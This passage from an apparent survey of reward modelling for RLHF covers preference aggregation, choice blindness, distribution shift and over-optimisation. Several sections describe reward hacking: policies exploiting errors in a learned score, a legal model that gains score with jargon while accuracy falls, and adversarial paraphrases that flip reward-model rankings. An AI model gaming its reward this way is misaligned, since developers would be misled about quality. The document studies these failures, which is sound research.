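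Cycles in raw labels are weak evidence against a single score, since they can arise by chance. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and each pair of the three summaries from earlier, with utilities of 1.2, 0.4 and −0.3, gets one label, the labels form a cycle about 17% of the time. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built reward models from a large curated dataset, treats the Bradley-Terry model as a smooth approximation to noisy and partly cyclic preferences. Its pipeline corrects or down-weights labels that form cycles and contradict a trusted reward model. This is sensible for accidental cycles, but if a cycle reflects real disagreement among three groups of raters, the pipeline favours some raters over others without anyone having decided whom to favour.

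AI judges produce cycles too. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) recorded inconsistencies of this kind in 10.8% of cases for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. More capable models tend to produce fewer cycles. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found a correlation of −0.67 across 20 models between capability and the probability of a cycle on questions from Quora. Some of the cycles came from models that favour the answer in a certain position. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers another explanation, that a model may switch between several orderings, each consistent in itself. Its cycles would then arise much as they do with the three raters, from combining consistent orderings.

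### Strong minorities

A score can also go wrong when there are only two answers and no cycle is possible. Suppose 60% of raters favour A by 2 units of utility and the other 40% favour B by 4. If each rater chooses as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the majority pick A 88% of the time and the minority pick it 1.8% of the time. Overall, A wins about 54% of comparisons, and the fitted utility function scores A 0.14 higher than B. But A's average advantage is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4, so B has the higher average utility.

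This happens because the logistic curve flattens out. Doubling a rater's preference from 2 units to 4 only increases how often they pick their favourite from 88% to 98%. Even if the minority's preference were infinitely strong, A would still win 53% of comparisons.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that when the differences between continuations follow a normal distribution, the standard fit over many pairs weights each rater by the average variance of their choices, p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing one continuation over the other. Raters with the firmest preferences therefore get the least weight, because the variance falls as choices become more consistent. It is about 0.105 for a choice that goes one way 88% of the time and about 0.02 for one that does so 98% of the time.

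One remedy, the sign estimator, changes the loss used to fit the utility function. The standard loss depends on the probability the function gave to the rater's choice, while the sign estimator's loss depends only on whether the function ranked the pair the same way as the rater. The fitted function therefore agrees with the majority where possible, but it isn't fitted to the size of each majority. This recovers the order of average utilities if raters differ symmetrically, meaning that deviations of any given size are equally common above and below the average. The standard fit can be biased even under this condition.

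The sign estimator would still rank A first in the 60/40 example, where A wins most comparisons. The symmetry fails there because the majority sits 2.4 units to one side of the average and the minority 3.6 units to the other.

Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated personas, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one answer over the other in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The standard fit ranked about 13% of pairs differently from the personas' average utility, and the sign estimator less than 8%. The sign estimator also did better than sorting the personas into two, three or five groups and fitting a function to each. These results are encouraging because the personas didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly. But one language model simulated all 200 personas,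 so the test has the same weakness as experiments with a gold model.

No method can solve the problem completely from such choices. If every rater favoured A by 0.14 units, A would also win 54% of comparisons, and ranking it first would be right. With one comparison per rater, the data from this population would look the same as those from the divided one. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how large the resulting loss in average utility can be when each rater's utilities lie between 0 and 1. If raters pick an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99.3% of the time, then for some populations no method achieves more than about 40% of the best possible average utility, however many raters answer. This is a worst case, and the usual loss could be far smaller.

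Average utility is also a debatable target. These models treat a consistent preference as a strong one, so a copy editor who always picks the answer with British spelling would appear to care enormously about spelling. Aouad and colleagues interpret firm choices as a sign that the rater cares more or knows more, which will sometimes be wrong. Developers also judge the final policy by its win rate, which measures how often its answers are chosen. A policy that writes A beats one that writes B by that measure, so the fitted score in the 60/40 example ranked them correctly.

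### A voting rule nobody chose

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers who fit one function to many people's choices are already combining votes, but badly and without making the process visible. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) had proved that the standard method amounts to the Borda count, which ranks options by how often they win against the others.

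The choice of voting rule can decide the result. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 voters rank three options. Four vote ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA.

| Rule | How it works | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Two points for each first place, one for each second | C, B, A |
| Instant runoff | Remove the option with the fewest first places, then recount | A, B, C |
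| Ranked pairs | Follow the majority on each pair, dropping the narrowest majority if they form a cycle | B, C, A |

Borda puts C first by 25 points to 24, although 13 of the 23 voters prefer B to C.

Near-copies of an answer, which language models often produce, can also distort the Borda count. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B. Now add B′, a slightly worse version of B, so that 60% rank the answers A, B, B′ and 40% rank them B, B′, A. If raters compare every pair equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with B′, for an average of 70%. The fitted function now ranks B above A, even though 60% of raters still prefer A to B.

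Raters can also exploit the rule used to combine their scores. If scores are averaged, two raters give an answer 6 out of 10, and a third thinks it deserves 3, the third rater can lower the average from 5 to 4 by reporting 0 instead of an honest 3. The median would be 6 either way.

Switching to another rule won't remove every fault. Arrow's 1951 theorem shows that no rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking meets a short list of reasonable conditions unless one person dictates the result. Conitzer and colleagues therefore want developers to choose the rule openly. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks each set of answers, an explicit rule combines the rankings, and developers fit the utility function to the result. In another, a model learns to predict how people with given characteristics would rate an answer, and developers combine its predictions for a representative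 sample of the population.

Both proposals work with preferences gathered only once. The first multiplies the cost of labelling by the size of the jury. The second would let developers change the voting rule later without new labels, if the predictions are good.

### How firmly people hold a preference

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when their stated preference is replaced with its opposite. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a swap "choice blindness" and first demonstrated it with photographs of faces. Wu recruited 50 people on the crowdwork site Prolific, and each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. For four of the pairs, the next page presented the rejected answer as the one the participant had selected and asked them to explain why they had selected it.

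Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants noticed none. One participant had chosen an answer that explained why the name Lucifer refers to the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

The 91% figure makes participants' preferences look weaker than they were. In 34.5% of the swaps, participants didn't object, but their explanation matched the answer they had originally chosen. The explanation matched the substituted answer in only 21%, and most of the rest were too vague to classify. Ordinary labelling also involves no swaps, so the dataset records the original choice. The experiment shows that people monitor their choices poorly and explain them unreliably, but it doesn't show what share of labels is wrong.

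In a second experiment, Wu ran a similar test on 15 language-model judges, with 200 pairs per condition. After a model had chosen an answer and explained why, the experimenter thanked it for choosing the other one. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33%. Deleting the model's explanation from the conversation made four models accept the false claim significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When the experimenter instead named the model's choice correctly but urged it to reconsider, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. A judge that labels each pair once, without being challenged afterward, avoids most of these errors.

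The third experiment randomly flipped labels in Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 training pairs and fitted utility functions to them. Flipping 16.3% of labels halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers for an 86-million-parameter model, while halving it for a 2-billion-parameter model took 32.6%. Accuracy on held-out pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were flipped. A smaller gap does no harm to a loop that uses only the ranking. Which pairs are mislabelled matters more, and people are least sure about close pairs. With 30% of labels flipped, the smaller model reversed its ranking on 40% of test pairs if the flips were on the closest pairs, and on 23% if they were on the clearest.

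Wu then used the fitted functions to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and judged the picks with the function fitted to unflipped labels. When 50% of the labels were flipped, they contained no information, so picking the highest-scoring answer was no better than picking at random. But the scores from the function fitted to those labels still rose with the number of answers, so a developer watching them would have thought the picks were steadily improving.

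None of these experiments asked people the same question twice. The earlier study did, and people repeated their choice 68% of the time. If each person has a favourite in every pair and picks it with the same probability each time, that probability is 80%. A utility function can accommodate random noise like this.

A single score can't represent raters' judgement if their favourite depends on how the question is put. Wu cites a classic experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none mentioned its position. Shuffling the order fixes that bias, but effects of wording or layout are harder to remove, and raters' standards may also change during a project. Conitzer and colleagues doubt whether "true" values always exist behind such effects, and worry that developers could use "corrections"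 to discard inconvenient feedback.

### A policy that no rival beats

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) replaces the score with a pairwise preference model, which can represent cycles. Training becomes a game in which two policies answer the same prompt, and each is trained to maximise the probability that people prefer its answer, minus the usual KL penalty. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither policy can do better by changing alone. Because the game is symmetric, both policies end up the same, and no rival can beat the resulting policy more than half the time once the penalties are counted.

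Without the penalty, in the three-rater example, a policy that always writes A loses two times in three to one that always writes C. A policy that writes A, B and C each a third of the time does better. Against a rival that always writes C, its answers A, B and C win 1/3, 2/3 and 1/2 of the time, so it wins half the time overall. It also wins half the time against a rival that always writes A or always writes B, so this mixture is the equilibrium.

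*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) argues that a policy that mixes its answers represents a divided public better. Its example has three groups whose preferences form a cycle. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the equilibrium policy gives the three answers 35%, 35% and 30% of the time. A fitted score rates one answer very slightly higher than the others, and a policy that maximises the score gives only that answer. If the first group grew to just over a third of the population, the score-maximising policy would switch entirely to another answer.

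The KL penalty makes this contrast smaller in practice. If β is 0.1 and the starting model writes the three answers equally often, the policy trained on the score would write them about 45%, 32% and 23% of the time.

The game does little for strong minorities. In the 60/40 example, A beats B 54% of the time, so without a penalty the equilibrium policy always writes A. Liu and colleagues prove that the equilibrium mixes answers only when no single answer beats all the others. Still, Gölz and colleagues show that when each rater gives one comparison, no method has a better worst-case guarantee than the game, and standard RLHF can do far worse.

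Developers can also fit the pairwise model to comparisons before training the policy against it, as Munos and colleagues do. They expect this model to depend less than a score does on which texts were in the data. The near-copy example shows why, since adding B′ changed the fitted scores of A and B but not the 60% preference for A over B. This advantage is guaranteed only with unlimited data and a perfect model. A real pairwise model can still be wrong about texts unlike those it was fitted to.

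An experiment by Ye and colleagues shows that a pairwise model learned beforehand can supply the judgements for the whole training loop. They compared a policy trained on one initial batch of comparisons with one that received new judgements over three rounds. The second won 78% of comparisons between the two, which they present as a reason to keep asking for preferences during training. But a fixed pairwise model based on LLaMA3-8B supplied those preferences and also judged the result. GPT-4 also rated the second policy higher, with a win rate of 17.7% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 9.4% for the first.

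There is little evidence that people prefer policies trained with pairwise models to those trained on a score. On summaries, a language model judge preferred the best version from Munos and colleagues to their RLHF baseline about 60% of the time. They warn that the comparison wasn't designed to show which method is better, because the two relied on different fitted models. Pairwise models do better on mathematics and code, probably because seeing two solutions side by side makes errors easier to spot. This doesn't show that cycles in preferences matter, since judging answers by correctness doesn't produce cycles.

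*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) combines the two approaches by adding a second term, which can represent cycles, to an ordinary score. The model avoids judging every pair, and its computation grows in proportion to the number of candidates. With a 2-billion-parameter model, the method gained about 1.2 points on the benchmark RewardBench 2. A gain this small suggests that cycles are not a large part of what the benchmark measures.

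### What asking again would change

In the full loop, people compare new text in every round, but the same 60% and 40% still answer, and the fit combines their choices in the same way. The limit that Gölz and colleagues found holds for any number of comparisons. A rater who picks their favourite 80% of the time in the first round will presumably do so in the fifth. An oracle that returns people's true judgement is as idealised as a function that stores it, so disagreement between raters and instability in their choices are not reasons to prefer the later human rounds.

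Changing the kind of data collected would help more than collecting data later. Several raters could judge the same pair, and some raters could judge a pair again after a delay. Developers could also record who gave each label, so that a fitting method that uses this information can estimate how firm a person's preferences are from their many answers. All of this can be done in a single collection, but repeating judgements reduces the range of texts covered. With five raters per pair, 20,000 judgements cover 4,000 pairs instead of 20,000.

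## Why the fitted score becomes less accurate as the model changes

Collecting better comparisons makes a utility function more accurate on the kind of text that people compared. Training then moves the policy towards other kinds of text, where the function may be less accurate. Statisticians call this distribution shift, meaning that the function is applied to data that differs from the data used to fit it.

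Suppose a single number x measures how much detail a continuation gives. Readers want some detail but not too much, so true utility equals x up to x = 1 and 2 − x after that. The starting model writes continuations with x between 0 and 1, and developers fit a straight line, r(x) = x, to comparisons of them. The line ranks every pair of these continuations correctly, but it keeps rising past x = 1, so training pushes the policy to higher x. At x = 3, the line predicts a utility of 3, but the true utility is −1, which is worse than anything the starting model wrote.

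This error occurs because a straight line can't bend and nobody compared any text beyond x = 1. Giving some old comparisons more weight can compensate for the first cause if those comparisons come from the region where the policy now writes. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 comparisons were between continuations with x from 1 to 3. A line fitted to all 1,000 would still slope upwards, because the other 950 outweigh the 50. Counting each of the 50 a hundred times would make the line slope downwards, and it would then correctly rank the text of a policy that writes at x = 2 or 3. It would be wrong between 0 and 1, but the policy no longer writes there.

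If there are no comparisons beyond 1, developers have nothing to reweight. A more flexible function doesn't help either, because a curve that turns down at 1 fits the data as well as one that keeps rising. Which curve the developers get depends on the network rather than on human judgments, and only new labels from beyond 1 can show which is correct.

### Why the best fit changes

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse the case where the function is too simple. Let L(r, π) be the average Bradley-Terry loss of a utility function r on pairs that policy π writes and people label. Their argument runs as follows:

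1. People compare text from the starting model π₀, so fitting minimises L(r, π₀). With unlimited labels, it finds r°, the best available function for that text.
2. Reinforcement learning changes the policy from π₀ to π, and r° now has to score text from π.
3. The best available function for the new text is r*, which minimises L(r, π). By definition, L(r°, π) is at least as large as L(r*, π).
4. In general the two losses are equal only while π is still π₀, before the first update.
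5. Every later update therefore relies on a function that is not the best one for the text it scores, and training can end at the wrong policy however many labels people provide.

The fourth step assumes that no available function matches human preferences everywhere. If one did, unlimited data would identify it at the start, and it would stay the best for every later policy. The assumption is reasonable for human judgement, but the argument doesn't show how much accuracy is lost as a result. For a large network that closely approximates human preferences, this loss could be small.

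If the function is too simple, developers can refit it to the old comparisons with more weight on the pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. The right weights follow from the probability that a given pair enters the data. For the current policy, this is

P(pair | π) = P(x) · π(y_c|x) · π(y_r|x) · P(y_c preferred to y_r | x)

The same expression holds for the starting model, with π₀ in place of π. Dividing one by the other cancels the probability of the prompt and the probability of the human choice, because neither depends on the policy:

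w = [ π(y_c|x) · π(y_r|x) ] / [ π₀(y_c|x) · π₀(y_r|x) ]

The loss on the current policy's text is a sum of P(pair | π) times the loss for each pair. Multiplying and dividing every term by P(pair | π₀) turns this into an average over the old pairs:

L(r, π) = average over old pairs of w · ( −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ) )

Importance weighting adjusts the existing comparisons to the current policy without new text or labels. If the policy is three times as likely as the starting model to write the preferred continuation and half as likely to write the rejected one, the pair gets a weight of 1.5. The method requires the existing data to include the kinds of text the policy now writes. Infinite data would always meet this requirement, because language models give every text a probability above zero. But a set of 20,000 pairs will almost certainly lack a continuation that the starting model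 writes once in a billion attempts.

Large weights also make the fit unreliable. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons. If the largest weight is 10, developers would need about 100 times as many comparisons to get the same bound as with a largest weight of 1.

Real weights can be far larger than 10. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) connects these weights to the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, in which π/π₀ is proportional to exp(r/β). With β at 0.05, the setting in most of the experiments below, a continuation that scores one point higher gets a weight about 485 million times larger, so one or two pairs would determine the whole fit.

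### How well reweighting works

Ackermann and colleagues first tried the method on a toy problem where the true utility is a bumpy two-dimensional surface and the learned utility function is a network with only four hidden units. The first fitted function was accurate near the starting policy but quickly lost accuracy as the policy moved, so true utility rose and then fell. Refitting with weights after every 200,000 samples brought the policy close to the optimum in three stages.

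The language experiments used 278,496 pairs sampled from the starting model and labelled by a gold reward model. The policy trained in three stages of 100,000 samples. Before the second and third stages, the researchers refitted the utility function to the same pairs with new weights. The ordinary method used the first function throughout. The table gives win rates against reference answers, as judged by the gold model.

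| Task and policy | Starting model | Ordinary training | With refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The results for Pythia 1B summaries are averages over three runs, and the others come from single runs. The 28-point gain for Pythia 2.8B is probably due more to a bad baseline than to refitting, since plain DPO reached 64.8% with that model. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, the win rate for Pythia 1B summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The extra refitting added about a fifth to the training time.

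The method changed more than the weights, however. At each new stage, the team also reset part of the training algorithm and began measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of from the starting model. They tested these changes separately in single runs on Pythia 1B summaries:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.6% |
| Reset only | 60.0% |
| Moved KL reference only | 67.5% |
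| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original utility function accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points. Evidently, optimizing the original function could still improve the policy, but the KL penalty had prevented this. Lowering β alone also improved ordinary training, though not to the level of the full method.

That leaves 4.2 points attributable to refitting, based on one run of each method. In the main experiment, the standard deviation between runs was about two to three points.

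The weights can hardly explain even this remainder. To keep them manageable, the team capped each weight at 10 and then raised it to the power 0.001. A weight of 10 becomes 1.002, and a weight of e^−100, which is practically zero, becomes 0.90. The refit therefore weighted nearly all pairs about equally. Flattening the weights less didn't help. In a separate two-stage test without the cap, the win rate was 72.2% with an exponent of 0.03 and 74.3% with 0.001.

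The ablations don't include a refit with equal weights, which would show whether the weights matter. A newly fitted network may make somewhat different mistakes from the old one, and this alone could stop the policy from further exploiting the old network's mistakes. The argument that the best fit changes as the policy changes is sound, but these experiments are weak evidence that importance weighting corrects for this in language models.

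*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the utility function access to the policy's internal activations, so that its scores can adjust as the policy changes. The paper's example is a function that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Activations may help detect that a policy has begun to apologise everywhere, but they contain no new information about whether people like the apologies.

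### Low error and high regret

A utility function can do well on held-out comparisons and still produce a bad policy. According to Ackermann and colleagues' summary, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) shows that a function with a small training error can lead to a policy with large regret once the text shifts. Regret is the difference in utility between the best possible policy and the one developers get.

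For example, suppose a starting model writes three types of answer:

- Ordinary answers, with a true utility of 0, make up 89.99% of its text.
- Better answers, with a true utility of 1, make up 10%.
- Answers with a strange flourish, also with a true utility of 0, make up 0.01%.

The fitted function scores the first two types correctly but gives the flourish a score of 10. Its average error on the starting model's text is only 0.001, and the flourish appears in about 0.02% of random pairs. A collection of 20,000 comparisons would contain about four such pairs, and a held-out test of 1,000 would probably contain none. But the policy that maximises the score writes only flourishes, so its true utility is 0 when it could have been 1, the largest regret possible in this example.

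The average error can be 0.001 even if the error is 10 on a type of answer that appears once in 10,000, or 1,000 on a type that appears once in a million. In the earlier straight-line example, the error on the fitting data was zero.

### How over-optimisation develops

Over-optimisation means training so far against a learned score that the score keeps rising while true preference stalls or falls. Gao and colleagues gave the first careful measurements of it in 2022. They tracked the gold score R against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting model, and found that a simple formula described each of two ways to optimise:

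Best-of-n: R = d · (a − b · d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b · log d)

Best-of-n samples n continuations and keeps the one with the highest score. The constants a and b depend on the utility function and its data. Setting the slope to zero shows that the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

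For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. It is measured in nats, the unit that comes with natural logarithms. Keeping the best of 16 costs only about 1.8 nats, which seems safe, but repeated rounds add up. If each round taught the policy to reproduce its best-of-16 choices exactly, then two rounds with a frozen function would be the same as keeping the best of 256 continuations from the starting model, and three rounds the same as keeping the best of 4,096. With illustrative constants of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the formula gives:

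| Rounds | Equivalent to the best of | d | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 256 | 2.13 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 4,096 | 2.71 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 3.18 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 3.59 | 1.01 |

The fitted score would rise in every round. By the fifth round, most of the benefit from the later rounds would be gone. Real training reproduces the chosen text less exactly, so reaching this point would probably take more rounds.

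Gao and colleagues offer an explanation for the two terms in their formulas. If the function's errors were independent random noise, choosing high scores would partly mean choosing lucky errors. When true utility and noise both follow normal distributions, the real share of any gain in score is

Var(true utility) / ( Var(true utility) + Var(noise) )

If the standard deviation of the noise is half that of true utility, the share is 80%. True preference would then rise more slowly than the score, but it would never fall. The team therefore attributes the fall, and most of the b term, to text outside the fitting data. In their example, longer answers are always better in the comparisons, so the function may learn that longer is better without limit.

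In their experiments, b shrank smoothly as the utility function got larger. Policy size mattered less than they expected. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same divergence, with almost the same gap between fitted and gold scores. They also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a utility function deliberately, and that the formulas might fail for models that could.

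*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in DPO and similar methods. The reinforcement learning formula also fits their results, with GPT-4's judgements as the true score. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the logarithm isn't essential. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), over-optimisation can begin before training finishes one pass over the data.

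Written criteria don't prevent this loss of accuracy. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a policy on rubric scores for medical questions and tested it on HealthBench-Hard, a separate set of difficult health questions. The gold score rose to 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. For science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

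True preference doesn't always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) of selection among sampled answers. Depending on the fitted score's errors, true preference could also improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. A constant error does no harm, for example, so the effect depends on whether the errors favour the text that training selects.

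### What more comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean formula for how the benefit grows with the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the limit on how far the policy may move, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) )

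The smaller of log M and K limits the gain. When the budget K is small, the policy can't use all the information in the comparisons. Once K exceeds about log M, the comparisons can't support further gains, and more optimisation risks exploiting errors in the fitted score.

The proof assumes that true utilities are independent draws from a normal distribution. A policy can reliably choose good continuations only from those that appear in the comparisons, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly, as the square root of the logarithm of their number. Only a fraction p of all continuations is relevant to a given prompt, so the precise upper limit depends on log(1 + 2pM).

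To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues labelled up to 300,000 pairs with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They fitted utility functions of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used each to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts. For the smallest function, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M explained 99.0%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the result for √(log M) for this function. The pattern held when a third of the labels disagreed with the gold model's ranking.

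Collecting 100,000 comparisons at the start instead of 20,000 raises the theoretical limit on the gain by only about 7% when p = 1, but by about 20% when p = 0.001. The team added comparisons by adding prompts, always with text from the same starting model, so the result does not cover comparisons of text from a later policy. They also did not train a policy or use human labels.

### Scores that flip under rewording

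Training changes the phrasing of a policy's responses as well as their content. The responses can therefore come to differ from the fitting data even when their content is not new, and the fitted score may become less accurate because utility functions are often sensitive to phrasing.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) changes RewardBench pairs in 28 ways that should not affect the ranking, including paraphrasing and adding typing errors or quotation marks. It then measures how many percentage points of accuracy a standard utility function loses.

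| Category | Accuracy on original pairs | Loss from paraphrasing | Loss across all changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 5.0 | 15.3 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 6.6 | 16.6 |
| Safety | 84.6% | 11.8 | 9.2 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 4.9 | 20.7 |

Some of the changes are artificial, so the paraphrasing losses are the better guide to ordinary drift in wording. In the original benchmark's mathematics pairs, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a box, and the wrong one always puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats could reduce accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so part of the original accuracy came from recognizing the format.

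Wu and colleagues reduced the problem by penalising the function during fitting when it gave an answer and its paraphrase different scores. On Chat Hard, the drop in accuracy across all changes shrank from 16.6 to 8.7 points, but accuracy on the original pairs fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. In alignment tests, the more robust function led to better answers than the standard one in up to 59% of comparisons.

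Those paraphrases came from a model that had no information about the utility function. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) searched for paraphrases that would reverse a reward model's ranking of two answers. It found the five words in each answer that most affected the difference in scores, asked GPT-4o to reword them without changing the meaning, and repeated this until the ranking flipped, up to 15 times. This worked on 41.0%, 37.8% and 53.2% of the pairs that three public reward models had ranked correctly on Anthropic's harmlessness data. These figures measure how often a search can find a paraphrase that flips the ranking, so they are much higher than the error rate on ordinary rewording. GPT-4o may also have slightly changed the meaning of some answers.

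Training lies somewhere between the two tests. The policy has no direct information about which words affect the score most, but it generates many answers, and the training algorithm reinforces the ones that score well. Suppose 16 answers to a prompt are equally good, and differences in wording shift their scores randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest-scoring answer will score about 0.9 points above the average, even though it is no better than the others. If the same phrases raise the score on many prompts, the policy will learn to use them.

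### What a KL penalty buys and what it costs

The KL penalty keeps the policy near text that the function can judge, but it charges for every change in probability, whether the change is an improvement or an exploited error. The earlier example with the flourish shows the consequence. Using the formula for the best policy under a penalty, the three types of answer end up with these shares:

| β | Ordinary answers | Better answers | Overrated flourishes |
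|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 89.99% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 88.0% | 11.9% | 0.07% |
| 2 | 83.4% | 15.3% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 26.7% | 8.1% | 65.3% |
| 0.1 | about 0% | about 0% | about 100% |

A penalty strong enough to keep the flourish rare also prevents most of the improvement. With β at 2, the share of better answers rises only from 10% to 15%. With a weaker penalty, most answers come to include the flourish. No setting of β works well here because the function's error is ten times as large as the real difference in quality.

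Experiments by Gao and colleagues also suggest that the penalty has limited benefits. When they varied its strength, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the starting model. The penalty made the policy stop sooner, much as ending training early would, but didn't improve the text at a given distance. It raised the fitted score at that distance, which widened the gap between the fitted and gold scores. The researchers cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

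*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether a KL penalty can be enough depends on how common extreme errors are. In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large values are rare but not rare enough to ignore. If the function's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can reach any average score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model and being no more useful than that model. Such a policy behaves normally almost all the time but occasionally produces an output with an enormous, mistaken score. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper bound, loosening the penalty lets true utility grow without limit.

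Kwa and colleagues then examined two public reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for strings that one of the models, Starling 7B, scored unusually high. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the starting model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would raise its average score by about 0.02 with a KL divergence of 13 nats from the starting model. These results are reassuring about extreme errors, but the guarantee also requires errors to be independent of quality, and the researchers doubt that this holds in practice. For example, a function that overrates long answers makes errors that depend on the same features as quality.

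A small measured divergence does not prove safety either. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal questions with an automatic score. Between training steps 15 and 45, its score rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL divergence stayed below 0.01. If that figure is an average per token, as is common in training logs, the total over a 300-token answer would be about two nats. By the end of training, the model used more citations and legal jargon, its answers were 86 words longer, and its accuracy on a larger test had fallen by 43 percentage points.

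The work of Aouad and colleagues suggests that the useful KL budget grows with log M, where M is the number of comparisons, so five times as many comparisons justify only about 1.6 extra nats. Developers can't directly apply the same budget to reinforcement learning, which uses far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain in score. They still have to find the peak by checking the policy against something other than the function that trained it.

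## What is lost when the score and human judgement come apart

A fitted utility function and the people it stands in for can come to disagree in three ways:

- Training leads the policy to write text unlike anything in the comparisons, which is how over-optimisation begins.
- People's standards or circumstances change while the function stays the same.
- The function has a bias from the start, and training amplifies it.

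Asking people again helps when the text is unfamiliar or standards have changed. It helps much less with a bias that came from the raters, since the same raters will probably repeat it.

### Standards that people form while reading

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) built a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's output. A model suggests criteria and writes candidate checks, the developer grades some outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match the grades. Nine practitioners tried it on a prompt for extracting named entities, such as companies, from 100 tweets.

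The practitioners needed criteria to grade outputs but worked out those criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them first rejected any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. One participant twice marked an acceptable output as bad to stay consistent with earlier grades.

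Criteria drift limits what any utility function fitted beforehand can capture. Suppose two groups of raters give identical answers to the first 20,000 comparisons. The policy then starts ending its answers with an offer of further help, which no rater had seen before. One group finds this useful and the other tiresome. A function fitted to the earlier comparisons would be the same for both groups, so it must be wrong about the new behaviour for at least one of them.

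In the previous section's example of overly detailed text, readers already had an opinion that developers had failed to ask for. Here people form an opinion only after they see the behaviour, so a longer questionnaire at the start wouldn't capture it. Developers could show raters text from a stronger or more heavily trained model during the first round of collection, but they would have to guess which habits training will produce.

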